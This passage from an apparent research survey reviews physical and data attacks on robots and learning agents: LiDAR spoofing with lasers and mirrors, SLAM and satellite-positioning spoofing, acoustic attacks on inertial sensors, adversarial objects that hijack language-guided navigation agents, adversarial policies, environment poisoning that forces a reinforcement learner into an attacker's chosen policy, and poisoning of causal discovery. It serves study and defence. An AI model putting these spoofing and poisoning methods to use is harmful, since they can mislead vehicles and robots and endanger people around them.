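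They tested two sensors with different detectors. One sensor used pulse fingerprinting, which accepts an echo only if the interval between two successive pulses matches the one it sent. The attackers bypassed this check by firing even faster, so that some of their pulses matched by chance. The table gives the results at 60 km/h, next to the detection rates without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Ordinary sensor: detected without attack | Ordinary sensor: attack success | Fingerprinting sensor: detected without attack | Fingerprinting sensor: attack success |
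|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |

A car needs about 20 metres to brake from 60 km/h, not counting the driver's reaction time, so the ordinary sensor would have detected the pedestrian too late for the car to stop. At 20 to 30 metres, the fingerprinting sensor's detector missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack, so an attack success rate of 50 per cent is no evidence that the attack had any effect.

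Sato and colleagues also attacked a vehicle driven by Autoware, an open-source self-driving program. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. Under attack, it drove into the inflatable car at no more than 5 km/h. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped in front of a ghost wall and stayed there until the attack ended. The software found objects by grouping nearby points, so the attack did not involve a learned detector. The researchers did not test a self-driving vehicle at high speed.

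Attackers can also use mirrors instead of a laser. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used ordinary ones costing about 60 US dollars. If a mirror 8 metres from the sensor deflects a pulse onto a wall 4 metres from the mirror, the echo returns along the same path with a delay that corresponds to 12 metres. The sensor then places the wall 12 metres away in a straight line, behind the mirror. A mirror at another angle can hide a real obstacle, such as a traffic cone, by deflecting pulses away from it. On a real vehicle running Autoware, the false points entered the map of free and blocked space and caused emergency braking. Pulse fingerprinting should not help, since the echoes come from the sensor's own pulses. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) instead uses electromagnetic interference to disturb the sensor's internal circuits.

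Robots also use LiDAR to work out where they are. In simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), a program lines up each scan with earlier ones and infers from the shift how the robot has moved. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reported the first real-world attack on this process during a long journey, using a score for how vulnerable the scan matching was to guide the attack. Such attacks had worked mainly in places with few distinctive shapes, but *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) made them work in built-up areas and indoors.

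In one attack, a roadside laser creates a fake wall that moves towards or away from the robot. The program that estimates the robot's position pairs the wall's points with points from the previous scan and calculates that the robot itself has moved. It rejects pairs that are too far apart, which limits how fast the wall can move. If the limit is 1 metre and there are ten scans a second, the wall can move at up to 10 metres per second. In simulation, position errors were largest when the wall moved at 9.8 metres per second. With the limit halved, they were largest at 4.9 metres per second.

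Nagata and colleagues simulated attacks from 100 positions on each of three courses and counted a position error of at least 3 metres as a success. Averaged over three SLAM programs, the moving wall succeeded in 87.2 per cent of trials and an older, stationary one in 22.8 per cent. In indoor tests with a real laser and sensor, the rate was close to 100 per cent for all three programs. However, each program's indoor rate came from 100 runs on the same recorded data with different random seeds, not 100 separate physical attacks.

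*SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, traces the steps from a false scan to a crash. Hiding an object causes a collision only if the attack is nearly continuous, the object is close and the vehicle relies on LiDAR more than on its other sensors.

### Satellite positioning

A satellite positioning receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are weak by the time they reach the ground, and the civilian ones are public and unprotected. According to *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025), an attacker can therefore imitate them with cheap radio equipment. This imitation, called spoofing, makes the receiver calculate a false position, whereas jamming prevents it from calculating any position.

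A sudden jump in reported position is easy to notice, but a slow drift is harder to detect. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026) explain in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* that each reading in a slow drift is plausible, and only the growing gap between the reported movement and the vehicle's own motion measurements reveals the attack. At ten readings a second, a shift of 5 centimetres per reading adds up to half a metre in one second. Nagata and colleagues cite an estimate that an error of 0.29 metres can be enough to take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road.

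Vehicles usually combine satellite positions with data from other sensors, but they can still be spoofed. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) cites FusionRipper, a 2020 attack on such combined systems, and a later one called Ghost Navigator. A skilled attacker can keep the false track consistent with the roads and the vehicle's real movements, but this often requires knowing the vehicle's location, destination and route.

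Controlled tests have also spoofed GPS on real aircraft. *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones* (Harrison, 2026) describes a public dataset of 96 drone flights, 54 of them under deliberate spoofing. Some attacks gave the drone a single false location, and others gave it false coordinates that changed over time. *Norway spent 40 minutes convincing a helicopter's GPS it was flying* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that organizers of Jammertest, an annual Norwegian exercise, spent 40 minutes feeding a helicopter's receiver false tracks that led out to sea.

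An attacker may be able to crash one machine by spoofing another. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) describes a framework that searches for pairs of drones in which a false position for one endangers the other. Each test specifies the pair, the start and length of the attack, and whether the false position lies to the left or right. The search starts from a normal mission, in which the framework records each drone's path and how close it comes to an obstacle.

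Satellite positioning is the only sensor for which there are clear reports of attacks in the field. RNTF's *This Defense Makes Drones (and GPS) Think They're in Peru* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times article, describes Lima, a Ukrainian system that jams and spoofs satellite signals and apparently counters many Russian weapons. Livingstone's *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (2026) reports Lithuania's account of how Russia was steering Ukrainian drones onto the territory of NATO members. These reports concern machines that went off course during an attack and contain no sign that any machine later learned from the false positions.

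### Inertial sensors

Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure motion through tiny moving parts on a chip, which loud sound at the right pitch can shake. *Siren Song* (2025), a study of virtual- and augmented-reality headsets, describes the accelerometer's output as the true acceleration plus a false one caused by the sound:

measured acceleration = s(t) + A₀A₁ cos(2πFt + φ)

Here s(t) is the true acceleration, A₁ is the strength of the disturbance, A₀ is how much of it reaches the device, F is the pitch of the sound and φ is its phase, meaning where in its cycle the wave starts.

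The false part swings back and forth thousands of times a second, but it does not necessarily average out, because the device takes readings only at intervals. If it takes 1,000 readings a second and the tone is exactly 5,000 hertz, the wave completes five full cycles between readings. The device then samples the wave at the same point every time and records a constant acceleration that does not exist. If the tone is off by half a hertz, the false acceleration slowly swings from one direction to the other and back every two seconds. An attacker who wants a steady push in one direction therefore has to keep correcting the phase.

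*Banshee* applies this to the gimbal, the motorized mount that keeps a drone's camera steady. The researchers first measured how the gimbal responded to sound, then adjusted the sound's phase during the attack to turn the camera in a chosen direction. On a commercial drone, this could make the tracking software lose its target or switch to another. Earlier acoustic studies had mostly used phones, a toy car or a drone's control board. Like the headset study, *Banshee* attacked devices in use and did not examine what a system would learn from the false motion.

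### Altered objects in the agent's surroundings

An agent whose sensors work perfectly can still go wrong if someone has changed the appearance of an object it sees. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents*, using simulated agents that walk through a house to answer questions such as "What room is the chessboard located in?" These agents base each answer on several views from the walk, so the attack identifies the three views that contributed most to the answer and changes the surface patterns of the objects in them. The changes were small, at most 32 steps on the 256-step scale of pixel brightness.

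The attack reduced the share of correct answers from 50.23 to 6.17 per cent for agents that started ten steps from their target. Two older attacks designed for static scenes reduced it to about 16 and 17 per cent. The altered objects also worked when the researchers asked a different question about the same object (10.17 per cent correct) or started the agent somewhere else (8.19 per cent). They were less effective when a different graphics program drew the scene. None of these attacks changed the agent's parameters.

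The experiment also suggests that the agent had learned to identify a room largely by its furniture. For questions about location and arrangement, altering several surrounding objects left 4.67 per cent of answers correct, while altering a single object left 28.51 per cent. The gap was much smaller for questions about colour (3.56 against 9.88 per cent). Furniture is a sensible cue where nothing has been tampered with, but relying on it gives an attacker more objects to alter.

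Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*, went further and tried to choose where the agent would go. They attacked HAMT, a navigation model that follows written directions through simulated copies of real buildings. The attacker picks a large object, such as a sofa or cabinet, and a false route that starts beside it. A program then adjusts the object's colours step by step to make the model more likely to take that route. This requires white-box access to the model and a 3D copy of the building. The program optimises the colours across several different instructions and approaches to the object so that the attack will also work for directions the attacker has never seen.

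The researchers kept the model's parameters frozen and tested it on 273 new combinations of route and instruction from the R2R dataset and 254 from RxR, a dataset with longer routes.

| Outcome | R2R, unaltered | R2R, attacked | RxR, unaltered | RxR, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the object, in attacks meant to stop it | 0.98% | 75.98% | 14.17% | 25.20% |
| Ends at the attacker's destination | 3.66% | 21.61% | 5.51% | 20.47% |
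| Passes through the attacker's destination | 11.36% | 38.46% | 35.43% | 78.74% |
| Reaches the destination the user asked for | 82.42% | 53.85% | 59.06% | 25.59% |

Making the agent fail was thus easier than making it go to a particular place. It often passed through the attacker's destination without stopping there. Yang and colleagues think the model had learned in training not to stop early, because the routes in RxR are long. Mentioning the altered object in the instruction made no detectable difference. They connect this with earlier evidence that such agents only weakly link words to objects, much like the robot policies that barely depend on their instructions.

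Both studies took place entirely in simulation, without physical versions of the objects. In their 2026 survey, Liu, Guo and colleagues still list physical realizability as an open challenge for attacks on embodied agents. Unlike backdoor triggers, the altered objects exploit weaknesses left by ordinary training.

### Adversarial policies

An attacker who cannot alter objects or sensors may still be able to move around in front of the victim. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studied this in simulated games between two robots, including a penalty shoot-out, sumo wrestling and a game in which a runner must get past a blocker. Each robot senses its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints. The victims were already strong players, trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. The researchers kept the victims' policies fixed and trained a new opponent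 for 20 million steps, rewarding it only for winning. The opponent could observe the victim's actions but not its parameters.

In the blocking game, the new opponent won 86 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker. It stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over by itself. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of these games, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to win.

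To find out why the runner lost, Gleave and colleagues replaced only its information about the opponent's position with a fixed value. The masked runner won 99 per cent of its games against the adversary, but it lost 78 per cent against a normal blocker, up from 47 per cent without the mask. The adversary had therefore won by influencing what the runner observed, not by getting in its way. The runner's network also showed patterns of activity against the adversary that were rare against normal opponents.

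The method had limits. In sumo wrestling, a player that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead of lying down. In 88 per cent of games, one victim fell over while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62 and 45 per cent of the time, less often than normal opponents did. Attacks were also less effective against four-legged robots, whose opponents have fewer joints to observe.

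In MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack*, Gleave doubts that real attackers would add small amounts of noise to a system's input and thinks odd behaviour by nearby people or machines is a more realistic danger. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) continues work on such attacks, using large language models and looking for the critical states in which to attack. The comparison in *Banshee* includes an attack in which a person's path through the scene makes tracking software switch targets.

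### Does spoofed data reach training?

To show that a physical attack teaches a robot false causes and effects, an experimenter would have to retrain the robot on the falsified readings and then test it with untampered sensors. None of the experiments above did this, and none of the field reports describes a machine that learned from false signals. Researchers have had a practical reason to test attacks on models that are no longer being trained. Gleave and colleagues point out that operators of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then stop changing it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. But some robot fleets now retrain on data from their own runs.

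The closest existing case to teaching a robot a false cause and effect is an attack on its map. Nagata and colleagues cite an experiment by Fukunaga and Sugawara in which random false LiDAR points corrupted a map while the robot was building it, and *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) describes two other attacks that distort maps. A robot that keeps using such a map will continue to make mistakes after the attack ends. But a map records where things are, so an error in it does not by itself teach the robot that one thing causes another.

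Some researchers have deliberately trained systems on attack data, which made the systems more robust. Liu, Huang and colleagues trained a question-answering agent on scenes with altered objects, always with the correct answers. Its accuracy under new attacks was 23.56 per cent, compared with 5.67 per cent for an agent without this training. Gleave and colleagues trained their victims further against the adversary. This protected the victims from that adversary, but when the researchers repeated the attack, they found a new one that could beat the retrained victims by physically interfering with them.

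In both cases, the inputs were misleading but the answers or rewards were correct, so the systems learned to cope with the inputs. A robot that labels its own experience could instead learn the wrong response from an attack. If a car brakes for a phantom obstacle created by a mirror and its software records that it avoided a collision, the recording becomes an example of correct braking.

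## Mathematical results on how far a learner can be misled

The physical attacks did not retrain the robot. Mathematical work on reinforcement learning does study attacks that change what a system learns, though mostly in simplified worlds with a limited number of states and actions. The most pessimistic result is in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025), which proves that some attacks reduce the learner's reward even if it knows exactly how the attacker operates.

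### Attacks that the victim can and cannot undo

Suppose each site has a lamp that controls a gate. At half of all sites the gate opens when the lamp is on, and at the other half it opens when the lamp is off. A robot trains at one site, where an attacker may have reversed the wiring. It later works at the same site with the original wiring restored.

An attacker who always reverses the wiring will fool a robot that trusts its training, but engineers who know about the attack can correct what the robot learned by swapping "on" and "off". Lu and colleagues call the true transition kernel X and the false one the victim experiences Y. In a deterministic attack, X determines Y. If no two true kernels produce the same false one, a victim that knows the attacker's rule can work out X from Y.

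Now suppose the attacker tosses a coin before training and reverses the wiring only on heads. The robot finds that the gate opens when the lamp is on. Either this is the true wiring and the attacker left it alone, or the attacker reversed the opposite wiring. Each explanation has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the robot has learned nothing about the true wiring. Longer training doesn't help, because every trial depends on the same toss.

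| Attacker reverses the wiring | Chance of error if the robot trusts its training | Chance of error if it knows the attacker's method |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% |
| On heads | 50% | 50% |
| Always | 100% | 0% |

The attack that always reverses the wiring does more harm to an unsuspecting robot than the one that uses a coin toss. The coin toss helps the attacker only if the robot knows the attacker's method.

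The attacker does not need randomness, however. An informed victim is defeated because different true kernels can lead to the same observations, and an attacker can also achieve this by always showing the same kernel. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, two kernels are equally likely. Passing off the first as the second uses 1.5 units of the attacker's budget, and the reverse uses 2. Tossing a coin to decide which kernel to show uses 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.875 on average. Always showing the second kernel uses 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 on average and hides just as much. In their calculations, the victim's loss had already reached its maximum at a budget of 0.711, so the attacker did not need to hide everything.

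An attacker can also create a false kernel without changing the training world, by giving the victim false readings of its state. In the gate example, the attacker flips a coin and, on heads, inverts the open/shut sensor for all of training. With more states, the attacker picks one permutation (a one-to-one relabeling of the states) at random and applies it to every observation. There are 6 permutations of three states and 3,628,800 of ten. The attacker doesn't need to know the true kernel to do this.

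Lu and colleagues illustrate the idea with air defence. One side sends drones to find out whether the other has an unlimited defence system. During the probing, a defender that has one uses it with probability one half, and a defender that has none borrows one with the same probability. The probing side therefore learns nothing about what defence a full attack would meet.

### The least the victim must lose

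The value of a policy from a given starting state is the total reward the agent can expect, with later rewards counting for less. Lu and colleagues measure the victim's regret, R, by comparing the value of its policy with that of the best policy for the true kernel. They use the starting state where the difference is largest, then average over all combinations of X and Y.

Their theorem requires each possible kernel to have its own best policy. It also requires a number ε > 0 such that, under each kernel, every policy other than the best loses more than ε from at least one starting state. Pe is the probability of error for the best possible guess at X by someone who sees Y and knows the attacker's method. Then

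R ≥ ε × Pe

The proof turns the victim's policy into a guess about the kernel. If the policy is the best one for some kernel, the guess is that kernel. Otherwise, it is the kernel whose best policy comes closest in value. Whenever the guess is wrong, the victim's policy cannot be the best one for the true kernel, so it loses at least ε. The guess is wrong at least as often as the best possible guess, which gives the bound. The bound holds for any defence because the proof does not depend on how the victim chose its policy.

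Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how small Pe can be. For N possible kernels,

H(Pe) + Pe × log₂ N ≥ H(X) − I(X; Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about the true kernel before training, in bits, and the mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits that training reveals about it. H(Pe) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is wrong, which is never more than one bit. Replacing it with 1 gives a simpler but weaker bound:

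Pe ≥ (H(X) − I(X; Y) − 1) / log₂ N

With eight equally likely kernels, H(X) is 3 bits. If training reveals nothing, the bound is (3 − 0 − 1)/3 = 2/3, but the true error is 7/8 because the victim can only guess at random. If training reveals one bit, the bound falls to 1/3. With two equally likely kernels and no information, the bound is 0, although the victim is wrong half the time. A sharper standard form of the inequality keeps H(Pe) and replaces log₂ N with log₂(N − 1). With no information, it gives the exact error, which is 7/8 for eight kernels and 1/2 for two.

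### Losses in small examples

The main example has three states in a circle, numbered 0 to 2, and three actions called "left", "right" and "stay". Remaining in state 2 gives a reward of 0.95 per step, far more than anything else. Under one kernel, the actions do what their names suggest. Under the other, "left" moves the agent right, "right" leaves it where it is and "stay" moves it left. The kernels are equally likely, and the agent learns nothing from the attack about which is true.

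In an exhaustive search, the victim's best response was "left" in states 0 and 1 and "stay" in state 2. This policy takes the agent to state 2 and keeps it there if the names are right. If they are wrong, "stay" moves it from state 2 to state 1 and "left" moves it back, so it alternates between the two states and earns little reward. Lu and colleagues report a regret of 3.84, or 44.3 per cent of the value without an attack.

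The theorem guarantees only about a tenth of the reported regret. In this world, the mistake that adds the least regret is going from state 0 to state 2 by way of state 1, which adds 0.77. The victim has the wrong kernel half the time, so ε × Pe is about 0.39.

An informed victim also has trouble planning. When the kernel is known, there is always a policy that is best from every starting state. Lu and colleagues construct a two-state world with two equally likely kernels in which no policy is best from both states. From state 0, one pair of policies has an average value of 4.65 and the other pair 1.41. From state 1, the first pair has an average value of 5.17 and the second 5.89. They also show that policy iteration, a standard planning method that improves a policy step by step, can get stuck on the wrong policy when the kernel is uncertain.

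The researchers then attacked agents that learn by Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. In a small grid world, the agent moved in its intended direction with a probability of either 0.8 or 0.2, and a coin toss decided which probability it experienced in training. Its regret was larger than under a deterministic attack that it could reverse. In another test, a deep Q-learning agent learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. A coin toss decided whether the attack shifted all four of the agent's readings (the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular speed of the pole) by 0.3 throughout training.

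In both tests, the agents used policies they had learned and did not try to find the best response to the uncertainty. The results therefore show what happens to ordinary learners, but do not test the theorem's claim about every possible defence.

### Where the guarantee weakens

The proof covers a finite list of kernels, whereas friction, weight and delay vary continuously in a real robot's world. When two kernels differ only slightly, the loss from confusing them can be close to zero, and ε shrinks with it. The same happens with continuous actions, because there are always policies almost identical to the best one. An engineer could still apply the theorem to a few clearly different cases, such as a lamp that opens the gate and one that shuts it.

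The best policy must also differ from kernel to kernel. If the robot has a second route that is always quicker than the gate, it should take that route whatever the lamp does, so a false belief about the lamp does not worsen its performance. The theorem therefore applies only to false beliefs that change what the robot should do.

The guarantee depends heavily on what the victim knew before training. Suppose one of the eight kernels has a probability of 93 per cent and the other seven have 1 per cent each. A victim that learns nothing from training is then wrong only 7 per cent of the time, compared with 87.5 per cent when all eight are equally likely. An informed victim can ignore its training, so an attack can stop it from learning what training would have taught but can't leave it worse off than an untrained agent. An unsuspecting victim can end up worse off than that. Prior knowledge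 also matters for the permutation attack. In the test of that attack, the six possible kernels were permutations of one another and equally likely. If the victim had known, for instance, which state is hardest to leave, the permuted observations would have revealed part of the permutation.

Most importantly, the victim must have no other source of information about the true kernel. The permutation test contains one, because the attacker changed the observed states but left the rewards alone. Each action earns a different amount in each state (for example, "right" earns 1.3 in state 0, 2.3 in state 1 and 3.3 in state 2), so every reward reveals the agent's true state. An agent that plans with these rewards has to know them, so it could work out the whole permutation after visiting two of the three states. The agent in the test estimated the kernel only by counting transitions between the observed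 states.

The theorem fixes the victim's policy when training ends, but a robot that keeps learning during deployment can also get information from how the true world responds. In the three-state example, every action leads to a different state under each kernel, so a single step reveals which kernel is true. An agent that assumed for one step that the actions had their usual meanings, then switched to the best policy for the true kernel, would have a regret of only about 0.7, though a robot whose first mistake is a collision would learn too late to avoid it.

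There is also an upper limit on the harm an attacker can do by changing the kernel only slightly. The July 2026 slides *Adversarial Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Hassibi and colleagues) bound the error in a policy's value when the learned kernel is close to the true one. Suppose rewards never exceed 1 and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so that no policy is worth more than 10. If the learned probability of any set of next states is within 0.01 of the truth, the error is at most 0.9. A learner that chooses its policy using these mistaken values loses at most twice that, or 1.8. If the probabilities can be off by 0.06, the limit on the loss rises above 10, the most any policy can be worth, so it no longer rules anything out.

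### Forcing a chosen policy

An attacker may want a robot to do something specific, not just perform badly because the truth is hidden from it. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who changes either the rewards or the transitions of the training world so that a target policy becomes the best one. The attacker knows the true rewards and transitions but not the victim's learning algorithm. The victim treats the altered rewards and transitions as real and tries to maximize its average reward per step.

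The attacker looks for the smallest change that does the job:

minimize the size of the change, subject to ρ(target) ≥ ρ(π) + ε for every other policy π

Here ρ is a policy's average reward in the altered world and ε is now a safety margin that the attacker chooses. With two actions and 100 states, there are 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 other policies, far too many to check. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that it is enough to check the target's neighbours, the policies that differ from it in a single state, of which there are 100 in this example.

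Suppose a neighbour takes action a in state s. The quantity that determines the cost is

χ(s, a) = (ρ(neighbour) − ρ(target) + ε) / μ(s)

or zero if this is negative. All quantities refer to the unaltered world, and μ(s) is the share of time that the neighbour spends in s. If the neighbour earns 0.1 more per step than the target, the margin is 0.1 and the neighbour spends a quarter of its time in s, then χ is (0.1 + 0.1)/0.25 = 0.8. Lowering the reward for a in s by 0.8 is enough to make the target better by the required margin.

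An attack on rewards is always possible. If its cost is the largest change to any single reward, then

(α / 2) × largest χ ≤ lowest possible cost ≤ largest χ

The factor α measures how much the next-state probabilities overlap for the two least similar combinations of state and action. The attacks were tested on a chain of four states in which the actions "left" and "right" work 90 per cent of the time and otherwise send the agent to a random state. Here α is 0.1, so the lower bound is a twentieth of the upper one.

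Changing transitions is harder, because if all rewards are equal, no change to where actions lead can make one policy get more reward than another. For cases where rewards differ, Rakhsha and colleagues construct an attack that leaves the effects of the target policy's actions unchanged and makes competing actions lead more often to the state with the lowest expected future reward. For example, an attacker who wanted the robot never to touch the lamp could make the gate jam whenever the robot did.

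To work out the cost, let χ₀ be χ without the margin, which is the current advantage of a competing action. Redirecting that action as far as the attacker is allowed to would turn this advantage into a disadvantage β, a total change of χ₀ + β. The attacker needs a change of χ₀ + ε(1 + D), where D is the longest expected travel time between two states under the target policy. The construction works if β is at least ε(1 + D) for every competing action that needs changing. The cost for each action is then at most

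2 × (χ₀ + ε(1 + D)) / (χ₀ + β)

The factor of 2 arises because any probability taken from some states must be added to others. There is also a lower bound, which shrinks as the overlap α gets smaller or the differences between the states' prospects get larger.

In the four-state chain, the target policy was to always go right. Attacks on rewards worked for every margin tested, while attacks on transitions became impossible above a margin of 0.85. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the work, also covers attacks that change both at once, which could have a much lower cost than changing either alone. The bounds on the cost of this combined attack were loose. In one test they were 0.006 and 13.730, and the attack that the researchers found had a cost of 0.823. Cost stands in for the risk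 of detection here, but the theorems do not give the probability that anyone would notice a change of a given size.

An agent that learns as it goes is also vulnerable. The attacker feeds it rewards and next states from the altered world, leaving the results of the target's actions unchanged so as to pay only when the agent departs from the target. Over T steps, the expected share of departures is at most

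μmax × (expected regret in the altered world + 2V) / (εT)

where μmax is the largest μ(s) for any neighbour and V is a constant that depends on the altered world. Good learning algorithms guarantee that regret grows more slowly than T, so the share falls towards zero. The guarantee therefore works in the attacker's favour, because a learner that finds the best policy sooner also adopts the attacker's policy sooner. In simulations with an algorithm of this kind, both the departures and the attacker's average cost kept falling. With Q-learning they levelled off, because the agent never stopped trying random actions.

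These attacks differ in what they teach about cause and effect. If an agent keeps a world model, an attack on transitions gives it false beliefs about what the competing actions do, while an attack on rewards misleads it only about the payoff, not about where each action leads. The theorems guarantee the behaviour in either case.

Unlike the victim in the coin-toss attack, this learner does not account for the possibility of an attack. Rakhsha and colleagues acknowledge in the longer version that an attacker who minimizes cost leaves a pattern in the data that might let an agent infer the true rewards and transitions. They also modelled only physical changes to the next state. They note that changing what the agent perceives is harder, because the false observations must stay consistent with how the world behaves. In a small world, an attacker can keep them consistent by applying one fixed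 permutation to every observed state, but the unaltered rewards may still reveal the attack.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must have learned if it performs well when its world changes. They consider interventions, such as fixing a variable at some value or shifting it by a set amount, and random mixtures of these. The agent is told which intervention has taken place and must choose a policy without further training.

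They prove that if an agent chooses the best policy after every such change, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the true causal graph, with all its probabilities, for every variable that influences the reward. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction has errors that grow in proportion to the regret, and it may omit weak causal links. The theorem holds for almost all decision problems in which the best policy depends on the state of the world and the agent's decision does not change that state.

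The gate example illustrates the reconstruction. Suppose the robot decides only whether to drive, and someone else controls the lamp. As before, the robot gains 1 point for passing through, loses 3 for a collision and gets nothing for waiting. A robot that learned from the attacker's wire believes that the gate opens with probability 0.9 when the lamp is lit, so it then expects 0.6 points from driving. An experimenter tells the robot that the lamp will be lit with probability q and that otherwise the gate will be forced shut. The robot now expects 0.6q − 3(1 − q) points from driving, which is positive only if q is above 5/6. The experimenter can find the q at which the robot switches from waiting to driving, and use it to calculate the robot's belief of 0.9.

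A robot that correctly believes the probability is 0.5 would not drive at any q, so the experimenter replaces the gate that is forced shut with one that is forced open. The robot then expects −q + (1 − q) points, and its decision switches at q = 1/2, which reveals its belief of 0.5. Repeating the procedure with the lamp held off shows whether the robot believes the lamp affects the gate.

The theorem implies that a robot with the wrong causal model of something that matters to its reward must perform badly after at least one of these interventions. The deceived robot performs badly whenever someone lights the lamp, because it drives when it should wait. But the theorem does not guarantee that an intervention that exposes the error will ever occur in testing or in use.

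It also doesn't offer a way to escape an attack. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data do not identify, however strong its incentive to do so. The coin-toss attack creates this situation because two possible true kernels produce the same experience. No agent can be sure of doing well under both, at least until it receives other information.

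It also matters which world the regret is measured in. A robot that performs well after every intervention inside an attacker's simulator must have learned the simulator's causal model, including any mechanism the attacker added.

Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents that affect the world they act in, as most robots do. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that are not told which change has occurred and must infer it from their own experience and remember it.

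Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that pursues many different goals in one unchanging world that it can fully observe. Suppose it can achieve goals with up to n steps in sequence and its chance of success is never more than a fraction f below the best possible. Its choices then determine the probability P of each transition to within

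√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − f)))

For P = 0.5, f = 0 and n = 51, the error is at most 0.1. An agent that only looks one step ahead need not have learned any transition probabilities. The result also requires an agent to have less causal knowledge than the theorem about interventions does, since the agent need not know which of two things causes the other if they always change in the same time step.

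The researchers reconstruct the probabilities by offering the agent pairs of goals and recording which one it pursues. They tested the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

A variant of this method could help engineers examine a robot after a suspected attack. Richens and colleagues show that the same questions recover a robot's model of the world, whether or not it is true, if the robot acts consistently on that model. An engineer could then compare the recovered model with measurements from a trusted site and find the false transitions without access to the robot's parameters. The proof covers only finite environments that the agent observes completely, so it does not apply to a robot that learned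 from camera images.

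## Tests that poison causal discovery algorithms

A causal discovery algorithm returns a graph, so researchers who poison its data can count the false links instead of inferring a false belief from a robot's behaviour. So far, most of these tests have used tables of simulated patients, artificial numbers and laboratory measurements, not robots.

### How the PC algorithm draws a graph

Most of these tests include the PC algorithm, which Spirtes and Glymour introduced in 1991. Suppose a timer and a push button can each open a gate, and a bell usually rings when the gate opens. The gate sometimes sticks and the bell sometimes fails. The algorithm receives a table with one row per trial and one column for each of the four variables. It then works as follows:

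1. It links every variable to every other, which makes six links.
2. It tests whether each pair is independent, meaning that one variable does not help to predict the other. The timer and the button are independent, so it removes their link.
3. It repeats the tests on the other pairs while holding a third variable fixed. The timer helps to predict the bell, but not among trials in which the gate did the same thing, so the algorithm removes the link between timer and bell. It removes the one between button and bell for the same reason. Holding two variables fixed removes nothing more.
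4. It adds arrows. The timer and the button both have a link to the gate but are independent of each other. This is possible only if both arrows point into the gate, a pattern called a collider. An arrow from the bell to the gate would create another collider, which would contradict the result of step 3, so the last arrow runs from gate to bell.

In many graphs, the records don't determine the direction of every arrow. Graphs with the same links and the same colliders of this kind imply the same independences, so PC leaves a link undirected if its direction differs among those graphs.

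According to the survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), PC assumes, among other things, that the table includes every common cause and that every test gives the right answer. An attacker can target the last assumption. PC stops testing a pair of variables as soon as one test finds them independent, and *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (2026) gives an example in which a single wrong result leads to wrong colliders. In the gate example, suppose an attacker makes the timer and the button look correlated and leaves the other tests unchanged. PC then keeps the link between them and no longer identifies the collider. The arrow to the bell depended on that collider, so PC now returns four links and no arrows.

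### A few false records

In 2020, Alsuwat, Alsuwat and colleagues asked how few records an attacker must add, delete or replace to make the PC algorithm return a chosen graph that differed from the original by one missing, added or reversed link. Their group began this work in 2018 with the Chest Clinic network, a fictitious medical example with eight yes/no variables. They simulated 10,000 patients, ran PC, and altered the data until the graph changed. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in the Context of Bayesian Networks* (2019), they used 20,000 simulated patients.

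| Change to the learned graph | False records, 10,000 patients | False records, 20,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Link breathlessness to smoking | 74 | 67 |
| Link smoking to "tuberculosis or cancer" | 40 | 21 |
| Link bronchitis to lung cancer | 13 | 7 |
| Link a visit to Asia to "tuberculosis or cancer" | 3 | 7 |
| Link tuberculosis to lung cancer, which hides a collider | 8 | 4 |
| Remove the link between a visit to Asia and tuberculosis | 3 | 3 |

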